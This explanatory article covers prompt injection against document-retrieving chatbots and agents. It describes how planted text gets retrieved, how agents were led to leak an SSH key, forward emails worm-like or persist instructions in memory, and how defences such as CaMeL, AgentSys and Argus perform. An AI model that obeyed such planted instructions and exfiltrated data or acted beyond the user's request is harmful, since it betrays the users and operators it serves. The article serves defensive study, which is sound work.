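# Prompt injection against AI agents that retrieve documents, and how new techniques are tracked

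## How prompt injection reaches a chatbot that reads documents

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions in text that the software is meant to work on, such as a document to summarise, and the model follows them even though they came from neither the software's operator nor its user.

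The attacker doesn't need an account or access to the software. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction comes from content the system fetches rather than from the person using it. Companies now connect chatbots to their files, their mailboxes and the web, so a great many people can write something a given chatbot will read.

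### From the question to the answer

Many chatbots that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design that searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, partly because the knowledge a model learns in training is hard to revise, whereas a collection of documents is easy to replace. The paper's collection was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of up to 100 words.

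Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot how long staff have to claim back a train fare. The chatbot's index already holds the company's documents, split into pieces. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* describes a commercial service whose default pieces are 800 tokens (words or parts of words) long, each overlapping the next by 400. A separate model has turned each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. Two of OpenAI's embedding models produce lists of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. When the employee's question arrives, the model that embedded the documents turns it into a list of the same length, and the software compares that list with the ones in the index.

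The most common measure for the comparison, according to Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding q and a passage with embedding d, it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the embedding model represents the two texts as closer in meaning. Lewis and colleagues ranked by the top of the fraction alone, which gives the same order whenever all the passage embeddings have equal length.

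This example uses invented embeddings of only two numbers each, so a reader can do the arithmetic by hand. The question's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the company has three documents.

| Document | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel expenses policy | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Company credit card guide | (1, 0) | 3 / (5 × 1) | 0.60 |
| Canteen menu | (4, −3) | 0 / (5 × 5) | 0.00 |

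The software keeps the K highest-scoring passages, where the developer chooses K. Chang and colleagues use 5 in their experiments, and OpenAI's service returns at most 10 unless the developer asks for more. With K set to 2 for this tiny collection, the software keeps the policy and the credit card guide and drops the menu.

For the question "When did we go to the moon?", OpenAI lists a cosine similarity of 65% for a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, 43% for one about Neil Armstrong and 28% for one about eating a moon cake. The top-scoring sentence shares no words with the question, while the moon cake sentence shares the most. Embeddings can therefore find relevant passages that a keyword search would miss, but a passage can also reach the model without containing any word that an administrator might think to watch for.

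The software then assembles the model's input. Lewis and colleagues joined the question and the retrieved text end to end. Current systems add the operator's standing instructions and labels for the different parts, but they still join everything into one input. The model then uses this input to write its answer, which in this example is thirty days, according to the policy. If the chatbot is an agent, meaning a language model that can take actions through tools, the model may instead write a request to open a claim form or send an email, and the surrounding software carries out the request.

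### One planted sentence

A fourth document is a page of business travel tips on the company wiki, which any employee can edit. Most of the page is useful advice about trains and receipts. Someone has also planted a harmless instruction in it, a line asking AI assistants to end every answer with "Have a pleasant journey."

If the page's embedding is (0, 1), its score is 4 / (5 × 1), or 0.80, so it ranks second and pushes the credit card guide out of the top two. The software copies the page, including the planted line, into the model's input beside the expenses policy. The chatbot may then answer that staff have thirty days to claim and wish the employee a pleasant journey.

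The cosine formula does not account for who wrote a passage or whether it contains a command. It gives some accidental protection because a page on an unrelated topic scores low. Chang and colleagues found that planted text not tuned for retrieval never surfaced for natural questions in their 11 test collections. The wiki page is still retrieved because it is about travel.

A model may obey an instruction in a document because it receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. Developers intend the two to play different roles. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building this separation into the model's architecture, describes instructions as determining a function and data as the input to that function. But David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and he doubts that any fix will remove the problem entirely. Developers also train models to comply with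 ordinary requests, and a user might ordinarily ask for each answer to end with a set phrase.

Software marks the parts of the sequence with role tags, which are special tokens that identify a stretch of text as the operator's, the user's, the output of a tool and so on. Developers train models to give these roles different authority, so a model should use a fetched page as information without following instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how the model represents these tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag.

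They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still put the probability that the text came from the user at 76 to 88% on average, and from a tool at no more than 20%. The models therefore represent text that sounds like a user's much as they represent actual user text, whatever its label. The models could well represent the line on the wiki page that way too, since it is the kind of polite request users often make.

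Ye and colleagues also linked this measurement to behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarising a web page encountered the same planted command to send out a private file, with different text around it each time. The agent complied 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The researchers could take this reading before the model produced any output. The association is strong, but it comes from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and wording that raises the classifier's reading might also sway the model in some other way. The association did hold when the researchers controlled for which role the surrounding text claimed.

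In a separate run of 100 attacks on web-reading agents, however, a plain planted command succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time on every model except one small model, which complied in 26% of cases. Ye and colleagues think that models resist these commands by recognising patterns familiar from training, without reliably identifying where a piece of text came from. If they are right, a model's resistance to familiar wording does not reliably predict how it will handle new wording, so defenders have a practical reason to follow new techniques as they appear.

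### The name and what it covers

Prompt injection was discovered before it was named. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the security company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. On 13 May, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, might be open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with the first use of the term, four months before his own. Preamble did not make its report public until 22 September.

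Simon Willison, a programmer and co-creator of the web framework Django, popularized the name "prompt injection". He proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of the attack on 11 September 2022. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside's request included a warning that the text might contain a trick. Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In that attack, a programmer has built a database command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor can type a piece of command language and the database will run it. Developers were building on GPT-3 in the same way, by joining a fixed prompt to a stranger's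 text.

These early cases are direct injections, because the attacker typed into the application. They mainly put the operator at risk, whose translation service or Twitter bot produces something it should not. Indirect injection also puts the user at risk, because the text comes from a third party the user may never have heard of. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and surveyed the ways it can reach a model: web pages returned by a search, emails an assistant processes, personal files and code comments. They also describe a case that fits neither label well, in which a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing the injection it contains.

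They observed that Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search chatbot running on GPT-4, ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model past its safety rules. When the same sort of prompt arrived through a web page, the chatbot complied. Both prompts were jailbreaks, but only the second involved indirect injection.

Willison (2024) distinguishes the two terms in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. A jailbreak is an attempt to defeat the safety filters inside the model. Prompt injection is an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, and without that combination, Willison writes in a passage quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, there is no prompt injection. The pleasant-journey sentence meets this condition, though it breaks no safety rule. However, according to Pillar Security's *The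 terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, jailbreaking is classified under prompt injection in both the top-ten list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A product sold as protection against "prompt injection", or a count of incidents under that heading, may therefore cover jailbreaking, prompt injection in Willison's sense, or both.

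Planting false facts differs from prompt injection. If the wiki editor had written that staff have ninety days to claim, the chatbot might have repeated it and given the employee a wrong answer while working as intended, since it is meant to report what the documents contain. A detector, meaning a separate program or model that tries to flag planted instructions, would find nothing because the page contains no instruction. The remedy is to check who may edit the wiki and whether the page is correct. The results of the two attacks can still look alike from outside. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to summarise its search results wrongly by planting an instruction to do so, without having to falsify the results themselves.

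### From a wrong answer to a harmful action

An injection can do damage through the expenses chatbot's text, even if the chatbot can only write to the employee. Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where the chatbot could read whatever page the user had open, including text invisible to a person. They used test pages kept on their own machines. One injection told the chatbot to get the user's real name. In a sample session, with a researcher playing a journalist, the chatbot moved the conversation from the weather to the user's work, and then to whether the user wrote under a pen name. It later offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website, and such a link can carry the user's name to an attacker's server. The injection had asked the model to be persuasive but hadn't specified how.

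That route still needed a person to click, but an assistant with tools can act without one. Greshake and colleagues built mock assistants on OpenAI's models and gave them tools to search the web, read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email contained instructions that led the assistant to read the address book and forward the message to the contacts in it, where other assistants might read it in turn. They compare this to a computer worm. Every tool in these tests returned prepared content, and no assistant could reach a real system. The demonstrations are also single worked cases without success rates, so they show that such a chain of events can happen but not how often it would.

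If the expenses chatbot had an email tool and access to everyone's claims, the part of its input that held a pleasant wish could instead hold a request to mail those claims to an outside address. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means moving private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. The attack uses the chatbot's permission to read claims that the attacker has no right to see. David C compares this to a "confused deputy", the established term for a privileged program that an outsider manages to use for their own purposes, and advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

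In June 2025, Willison called the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta". The profile *Simon Willison* lists its parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An expenses chatbot that reads claims, reads an open wiki and sends email has all three. Removing the email tool and any other channel to the outside prevents the theft of data even if the model follows the injected instructions. It doesn't prevent all harm, since an agent that can delete or approve claims could still do so wrongly.

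An injection can last longer if the chatbot saves it to memory. In another of their mock assistants, Greshake and colleagues used an injection that led the model to save part of the planted text in its notes. They then reset the assistant, which behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. Reading the note put the planted text back into the model's input, and the assistant resumed talking like a pirate, as the text instructed. Similarly, if the expenses chatbot had saved the planted line from the wiki page to memory, it could keep ending its answers with the same sentence even after an administrator had deleted the page, searched every remaining document and found nothing wrong.

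## Whether the flaw can be repaired or only contained

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name, by using parameterised queries. The application sends the database a command with a placeholder, such as "find the claims filed by ?", and supplies the visitor's text separately instead of joining it to the command. The database then treats that text only as a value. If a visitor types SQL commands, the database searches for claims filed by an employee with that text as their name.

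David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent of parameterised queries. Those queries work because a database engine already handles instructions and data differently, and engineers can enforce that difference. A model handles both in the same way, and he describes detection, training and the marking of data as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. A model that summarises an email also has to let the email's words shape its answer, whereas a database can store a value without acting on its meaning. A repair would have to let the email shape the summary without letting it change the model's task.

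David C also fears a wave of data leaks like the one SQL injection caused if companies build models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of leaks to bring in safer defaults. His claim that models' vulnerability to prompt injection may be permanent is an engineer's judgement, which he words as a probability, and other researchers have looked for a proof.

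### What the proofs establish

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) considers a model that receives trusted instructions and untrusted text as one sequence and turns both into numbers with the same table. The one condition is that the model must make the same security decisions about any two untrusted texts that have the same meaning. Those decisions include whether to refuse, call a tool or save something to memory. For instance, adding a meaningless string of characters to an email should not change whether an assistant agrees to forward it.

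Their argument begins with how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal representations alone, whether a piece of text was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible classifier gets 5% of cases wrong. Pant and colleagues then point out that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that produces the security decisions, as it must if the model is to answer questions about that text. Finally, training covers a finite number of wordings while the ways of rewording a text are practically unlimited, so good behaviour on the training examples cannot certify good behaviour on the rest. They conclude that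 nothing inside such a model can guarantee the condition.

The result assumes that trusted and untrusted text share the same processing, that security decisions come out of that processing, and that the architecture enforces no unforgeable label of origin. It also assumes that the representations of the two kinds of text overlap. Pant and colleagues support this last assumption with measurements on one 8-billion-parameter model, in which system prompts and user messages differed most in the early-middle layers and less towards the output. The statistic they used can stay below its maximum even for two sets that do not overlap, so the assumption is plausible but not demonstrated.

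The theorem concerns guarantees, so a model might still behave correctly on every wording an attacker ever tries, even if nobody could have certified this beforehand. When Pant and colleagues tried five attack techniques on two small open models, both models refused the harmful request every time. The theorem's condition is also an imperfect stand-in for immunity to prompt injection, since a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would satisfy it. The theorem supports David C's advice to treat the risk as permanent, but it doesn't show how far training could reduce that risk.

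Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, give a narrower proof about filters that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. They prove that no such filter can do all three of the following: treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every result safe. They checked the proof by computer in the proof language Lean.

In a simplified version of the argument, every prompt has a danger score between 0 and 2, and prompts that score below 1 are safe. The filter must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Because it must also rewrite similar prompts in similar ways, it has to leave the prompt at exactly 1 unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe.

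A single borderline prompt would be of little concern. To show that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises near the borderline faster than the filter can reduce it. They also assume that prompts form a connected space, so that one can move from any prompt to any other without a jump. They state that the theorem does not cover training, new architectures, checks on the model's output, human review, or filters that block a prompt outright, such as a mail filter that discards suspicious messages.

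### Models that know where text came from

Pant and colleagues list ways to avoid their theorem's conclusion, including separate processing for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which text can influence which, and a program outside the model that authorises actions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes similar proposals as a major research direction. It describes the challenge as making labels showing where text came from "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

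*ASIDE* changes the embedding of every token that the application has marked as data. It takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a), a rotation of 90 degrees. A word represented by (3, 4) in an instruction would be represented by (−4, 3) in a document, and nothing written in the document can undo the rotation. The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. On average, attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time on one benchmark of indirect injections and 28.1% on another, compared with 14.7% and 45.6% for models that received the same training but only marked the data with special tokens. When the researchers left the planted text's embeddings unrotated, the model followed the text nearly twice as often, so the rotation itself accounts for some of the reduction in successful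 attacks.

A simple classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens in the first layer of an ASIDE model with 100% accuracy, yet ASIDE models still followed some of the planted instructions. A model can evidently encode where a text came from and still act on it, so solving the recognition problem in Pant and colleagues' first step would not be enough. All of these tests involved a single request and a single answer, not an agent working through a long task.

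Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, intervene more forcefully, in the attention mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens it draws on. Their application labels each token as coming from the operator, the model itself, the user (or another trusted source) or an untrusted source. The score that decides how much token i draws on token j becomes

score = (q · k) / √d + B

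where q and k are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, d is the length of those lists, and B depends only on the two labels. B starts at zero for most pairs. It starts at a large negative value where the model's own output, or the user's text, would draw on untrusted text. Models exponentiate these scores to get weights, so a B of −5 would cut a token's weight relative to the others by a factor of about 150.

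Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on four sets of injections, three of them unlike the training data. Between 17% and 33% of the same injections succeeded against an undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They also report that the protection held against attackers who had full access to the model's weights. These results are the best evidence in this section that the flaw can be repaired inside the model.

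The defence depends heavily on how text is labelled. In the training examples with injections, the planted sentence is labelled untrusted and the document around it is labelled trusted. A real application can't label text that way because it doesn't know which sentence was planted. If it did, it could delete the sentence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applications label everything from outside as untrusted, but a model asked to summarise an email would then give little weight to the whole email, including the parts the user wants summarised. They measured usefulness on 805 open-ended requests and found the modified model about as good as the original. Those requests test general helpfulness, so the result doesn't show whether the model can still make full use of a document labelled untrusted.

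### Limiting what a fooled assistant can do

David C advises relying more on safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do even when the model follows a planted instruction. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise this week's email about a warehouse project and send the summary to Dana, the finance director. One email, from a supplier, contains a planted instruction to send the company's contracts to an outside address and to describe the project as on schedule, although other emails mention a delay.

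The oldest safeguard is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. This assistant has to search the mailbox and send one message, so it doesn't need to open the contracts folder, delete mail or change forwarding settings. Without access to the contracts, it can't send them to anyone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential might let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there, so security teams must also check whom it is acting for.

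David C relays a stricter version from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The supplier has no right to send mail in the manager's name, so the assistant would lose that right when it opened the supplier's email. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from sending Dana the report.

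Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a similar test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes the state of a system or communicates externally.

The list resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but the last item also covers actions such as deleting a file. The manager's assistant has all three properties, as does the email assistant in Meta's own example. For such cases Meta prescribes supervision, for example by a person who approves each message before it goes out.

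Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes the rule as a provisional measure, meant to avoid the "highest impact consequences" until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. It also describes a diagram that labels any combination of two properties "Safe". That label overstates the protection, because an assistant that reads strangers' emails and private files but cannot send anything can still give the manager a false summary.

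Human approval has its own weaknesses. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) expect a vigilant user of an email assistant to notice a wrong recipient, but such a user could miss private data hidden in a message as non-printing characters. Tired or overloaded users may approve actions they should not.

Their alternative is to build the agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, the text cannot trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns, which give up different amounts of flexibility:

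- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. Planted text in an email cannot reach it, but it also cannot summarise the email.
- **Plan then execute.** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it opens any email. For the manager's request it would plan to search the mailbox, write the report and send it to Dana. Planted text cannot add a call to the list.
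- **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each email and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no. The software then combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model handles the results only by name, as sealed variables.
- **Code then execute.** The privileged model writes its whole plan as a computer program, which can call tools and quarantined models.
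- **Context minimisation.** The software removes the user's own prompt before the model writes its reply. This guards against an injection that a user typed, or pasted in by accident.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with rules on where data may flow. It would handle the manager's request roughly as follows.

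First, the privileged model reads the manager's request and nothing else. It writes a short program:

```
mail   = search_mail("warehouse project", this_week)
report = quarantined_model("summarise the project's status", mail)
send_mail(to = Dana, body = report)
```

Next, an interpreter, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, runs the program line by line. It puts the emails into the variable `mail` without showing them to the privileged model, so the supplier's text arrives after the program is complete and cannot rewrite it.

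On the second line, the quarantined model summarizes the emails. The planted instruction may well fool this model, but it has no tools, so it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `report`.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the rules allow the call to send it to its destination. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as tracking the origin of data in a graph and enforcing its policies at every call. A rule might allow text from the mailbox to go only to colleagues. Dana is a colleague whom the manager named, so the interpreter lets the message go out.

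The rules matter more when the program has to take a value from an email. If the manager had asked the assistant to send the report "to whoever requested it", the address would come from the mailbox. A sentence planted in an email could then supply an attacker's address without changing the program. Under the colleagues-only rule, the interpreter would stop the message and ask the manager to confirm.

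The contracts in the original request are therefore safe, because no line of the program opens them or sends anything outside the company. This would hold even if the quarantined model followed every planted instruction it read.

An injection can still change the report's text, because the quarantined model writes it. The report can wrongly state that the project is on schedule, leave out a complaint, include a link for Dana to click, or carry a new planted instruction for an assistant that reads her mail. It can also repeat confidential details from the other emails in the batch that Dana perhaps shouldn't see. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' version of this task, an assistant sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. They acknowledge that an injection in the calendar can alter the body of the message, though it can't change the sequence of actions.

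A developer can limit the damage with the map-reduce pattern. A separate quarantined model would read each email and choose among "on schedule", "delayed" and "not stated", and ordinary code would count the answers. The supplier's email could then corrupt only the supplier's own entry, which the supplier could have lied about without any injection. However, Dana would receive only a tally, without the explanation that made a written summary worth requesting.

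### What the protection costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's other drawback is that the program is written before any of the data is read. If an email says that the real figures are in a shared spreadsheet, the program cannot fetch them unless it already includes a step for doing so. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) aims to restore the flexibility to follow such leads while still keeping raw email away from the main model.

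An agent normally adds every tool result to one growing context and rereads it before each decision, so an early injection has several chances to work. When agents without defenses did tasks that took four tool calls, injections in the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for injections in the second.

AgentSys gives each tool result to a temporary worker with separate memory. Before the main agent sees any of the result, it defines a form for the answer, such as a list with a sender and a status for each email. The worker receives the raw emails and this form, but not the manager's request or the earlier conversation. After the worker fills in the form, the main agent reads only the completed form and can then decide what to do next, including looking for that spreadsheet.

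A worker may need more tools to finish its job. If it tries to use one that could change or send something, another model, the validator, compares the proposed call with the user's request and a list of previous calls. The validator is not given the emails, so text planted in them cannot reach it directly. If the validator rejects the call, a sanitiser (also a language model) strips instruction-like passages from the email and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

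Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys and CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, using OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model. Kashyap and colleagues tested CaMeL and their own system, Argus, on a set of tasks called ORBIT, in which an agent running GPT-5.1 carries out real commands on a Linux machine.

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
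|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo | AgentSys, isolated memory only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| AgentDojo | AgentSys, complete | 0.8% | 64.4% |
| ORBIT | None | 97.3% | 98.4% |
| ORBIT | CaMeL | 45.2% | 77.0% |
| ORBIT | Argus | 38.9% | 98.2% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped every attack but failed more than half of the tasks the undefended agent could do. It also used about seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with four times for AgentSys. Isolated memory provides most of AgentSys's protection, and its validator and sanitiser recover most of the lost tasks. Wen and colleagues attribute AgentSys's slight gain over the undefended agent to a shorter, cleaner context.

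However, AgentSys doesn't offer the same kind of assurance as CaMeL. A status field holds free text, and the software checks only that the form is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, so an instruction in that field can reach the main agent. The validator is a language model and can misjudge a call. When Wen and colleagues aimed attacks at the form and refined them automatically, the attack success rate rose to 2.1% overall and to 6.9% on the banking tasks.

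CaMeL's results on the two tests look contradictory, but the tests differ too much to compare directly. ORBIT uses a different model and counts an attack as successful if it works in any of five runs. Some of its attacks are in the user's own request, which CaMeL is designed to trust. ORBIT's tools probably also explain part of the difference. An attacker can do much more with a plan that allows running commands on a computer than with one limited to "send this text to Dana". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that commits to using only two common commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. A planted instruction could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

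### Enforcement by the operating system

Argus is meant for agents of that kind. It works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, so a command has to make the same requests to it regardless of the wording that led the agent to run the command. Argus attaches to a running agent without changes to the agent's code.

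Argus records what the user typed and uses only that text to determine what the user asked for. It then derives permissions from the request. For example, the agent may read a file the user named, but may delete it only if the user asked for it to be removed, moved or replaced. If the agent tries to send data over the network or change files outside its working folder, Argus pauses the operation and checks it against the permissions. It also tracks which processes have read passwords or keys, and which files and processes those secrets could have reached. If a command breaks the rules, Argus kills it but leaves the agent running, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

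Argus reduced task completion by an average of 0.7 percentage points across four models. Its benefit varied far more. Attack success fell from 97.3% to 38.9% for GPT-5.1, from 55.9% to 27.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 56.8% to 36.9% for GLM-5.2 and from 8.1% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. The success rates without Argus are some of the better evidence for the training side of the argument, since the same attacks almost always worked on GPT-5.1 but rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.7. Argus also raised false alarms in 27.9% of the harmless runs with GLM-5.2, though few of those runs failed as a result.

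Argus did best against attacks that ran unexpected programs or uploaded credentials. It did much worse against attacks made up of file reads, searches and web requests that a legitimate task might also need. If an operation could do damage outside the task and Argus's fixed rules cannot settle it, Argus refers it to a language model. It therefore still depends partly on a model's judgement, which the design was meant to avoid.

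Argus would help the manager's assistant if the planted instruction made it upload the contracts to an unknown server. It would probably help less if the assistant mailed them through the company's usual mail server, because Argus grants network permission by destination address and that server's address is permitted. Kashyap and colleagues also exclude from their guarantees any attack that uses only authorised operations, such as writing incorrect content into a file the user asked to edit. Making the assistant send Dana the requested report with the wrong project status is an attack of this kind.

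## Laboratory tests of whether a planted document gets retrieved

The safeguards described so far limit what happens after a model reads a planted instruction. The model reads it only if the search step selects the document that contains it. A company may have a million documents but give its chatbot only five passages per question, so an instruction outside those five passages has no effect.

Many earlier experiments did not test whether a realistic search would retrieve the planted text. According to Chang and colleagues' review, some researchers put the instruction in a user's latest email and then had the user ask about the latest email. Others built a collection containing little besides the planted text, or assumed that the user's question would contain special trigger words. Greshake and colleagues similarly used mock assistants whose tools returned prepared content. This approach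 is sensible for testing whether a model obeys what it reads, because a failed search would only waste a trial, but it doesn't show how often an attacker's text would be retrieved.

### The score to beat

The software retrieves a planted passage p for a question q if

cos(q, p) > s_K

where cos is the cosine similarity explained earlier, K is the number of passages the software keeps, and s_K is the score of the K-th best genuine passage. In the expenses example, the wiki page's 0.80 beat the credit card guide's 0.60. If the company had also owned a guide to rail fares that scored 0.90, the page would have stayed out.

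PoisonedRAG, which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is the attack most later work uses for comparison. It plants documents containing false facts. Each document has one part meant to get it retrieved and another meant to steer the answer. In the simplest version, the first part copies the expected question. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports a 90% success rate for the attack on standard question-answering tests. Planted instructions and planted falsehoods must both rank high enough to be retrieved, so much of the evidence on retrieval comes from research on falsehoods.

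### Eleven collections and eight embedding models

In a paper for USENIX Security 2026, Chang and colleagues studied planted instructions. Their attacker can add one document to the collection but can't read the others or access the internals of the embedding model or the language model. The attacker knows which question to target, and can send text to the embedding model through its public interface and see the numbers it returns.

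The researchers used 11 collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems, covering subjects from personal finance to COVID research. The largest holds 8.8 million passages. In each collection they sampled 100 questions, planted one document per question and recorded whether it reached the top five search results. The planted text was a blunt command to answer "Yes" to any question.

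This untuned text was never retrieved from any collection. The finding is limited because the command had no text around it about the subject of the question, unlike the planted line on the travel page.

The researchers then put a few extra tokens in front of the command, chosen to raise the passage's similarity to the target question. Five to ten tokens gave near-perfect retrieval in seven of the 11 collections. The paper's summary reports near-100% retrieval across all 11, which overstates the result for MS MARCO, a collection of web search results. Ten tokens worked for about 70% of questions in MS MARCO, and it took about 15 to pass 80%.

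The score a planted document had to beat, s_K, was a better guide to whether the attack would succeed than the size of the collection. MS MARCO is the largest collection, but its size doesn't seem to be what protected it, since the attack worked almost every time on another with 5.4 million documents. On MS MARCO, s_K was as high as 0.82 where the attack failed and averaged 0.75 where it succeeded. It averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack never failed. A company with several documents that answer a question well is therefore harder to attack on that question than a company without them.

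The comparison of eight embedding models, from OpenAI, Alibaba and others, used only the personal finance collection. The planted text was retrieved almost every time on all of them, and larger or newer models did no better at keeping it out. However, text tuned on one model often failed on another. Tokens chosen with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, while tokens chosen with OpenAI's averaged 74% across the eight. Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs to know, or guess well, what kind of embedding model the target uses. Keeping that secret gives some protection, but only a little if the company uses a popular commercial model.

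### One email and a private key

In the same paper, the researchers also tested whether a retrieved email could make an AI system carry out an attack. They took a real mailbox from the Enron email archive, had a language model write ten questions the mailbox's owner might often ask, and planted one email for each question. The user asked a multi-agent system running on GPT-4o to find and summarise the relevant email. The planted email told the system to run a script that read an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers, and sent it out. The paper's summary gives the success rate as over 80%, while its results table gives 80%, or about 40 of 50 runs (ten questions, each repeated five times).

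The table also includes an email that began with the user's question but had no tuned text. It reached the top five every time in this test, and the agents leaked the key in 56% of those runs. The most successful version combined the question with the tuned tokens. Since the tuning wasn't needed to get the email retrieved here, it must have helped by changing how the agents treated the email afterwards. The researchers required only that the mailbox's owner had more than 50 sent and received emails, so the planted email may have faced much weaker competition than in the standard collections.

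When the researchers skipped the search and gave the system the planted command directly, the success rate was 58%. In a single-agent version of the task with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 4% when the command was given directly and up to 26% when the search was included. Experiments that skip retrieval can therefore understate or overstate the risk.

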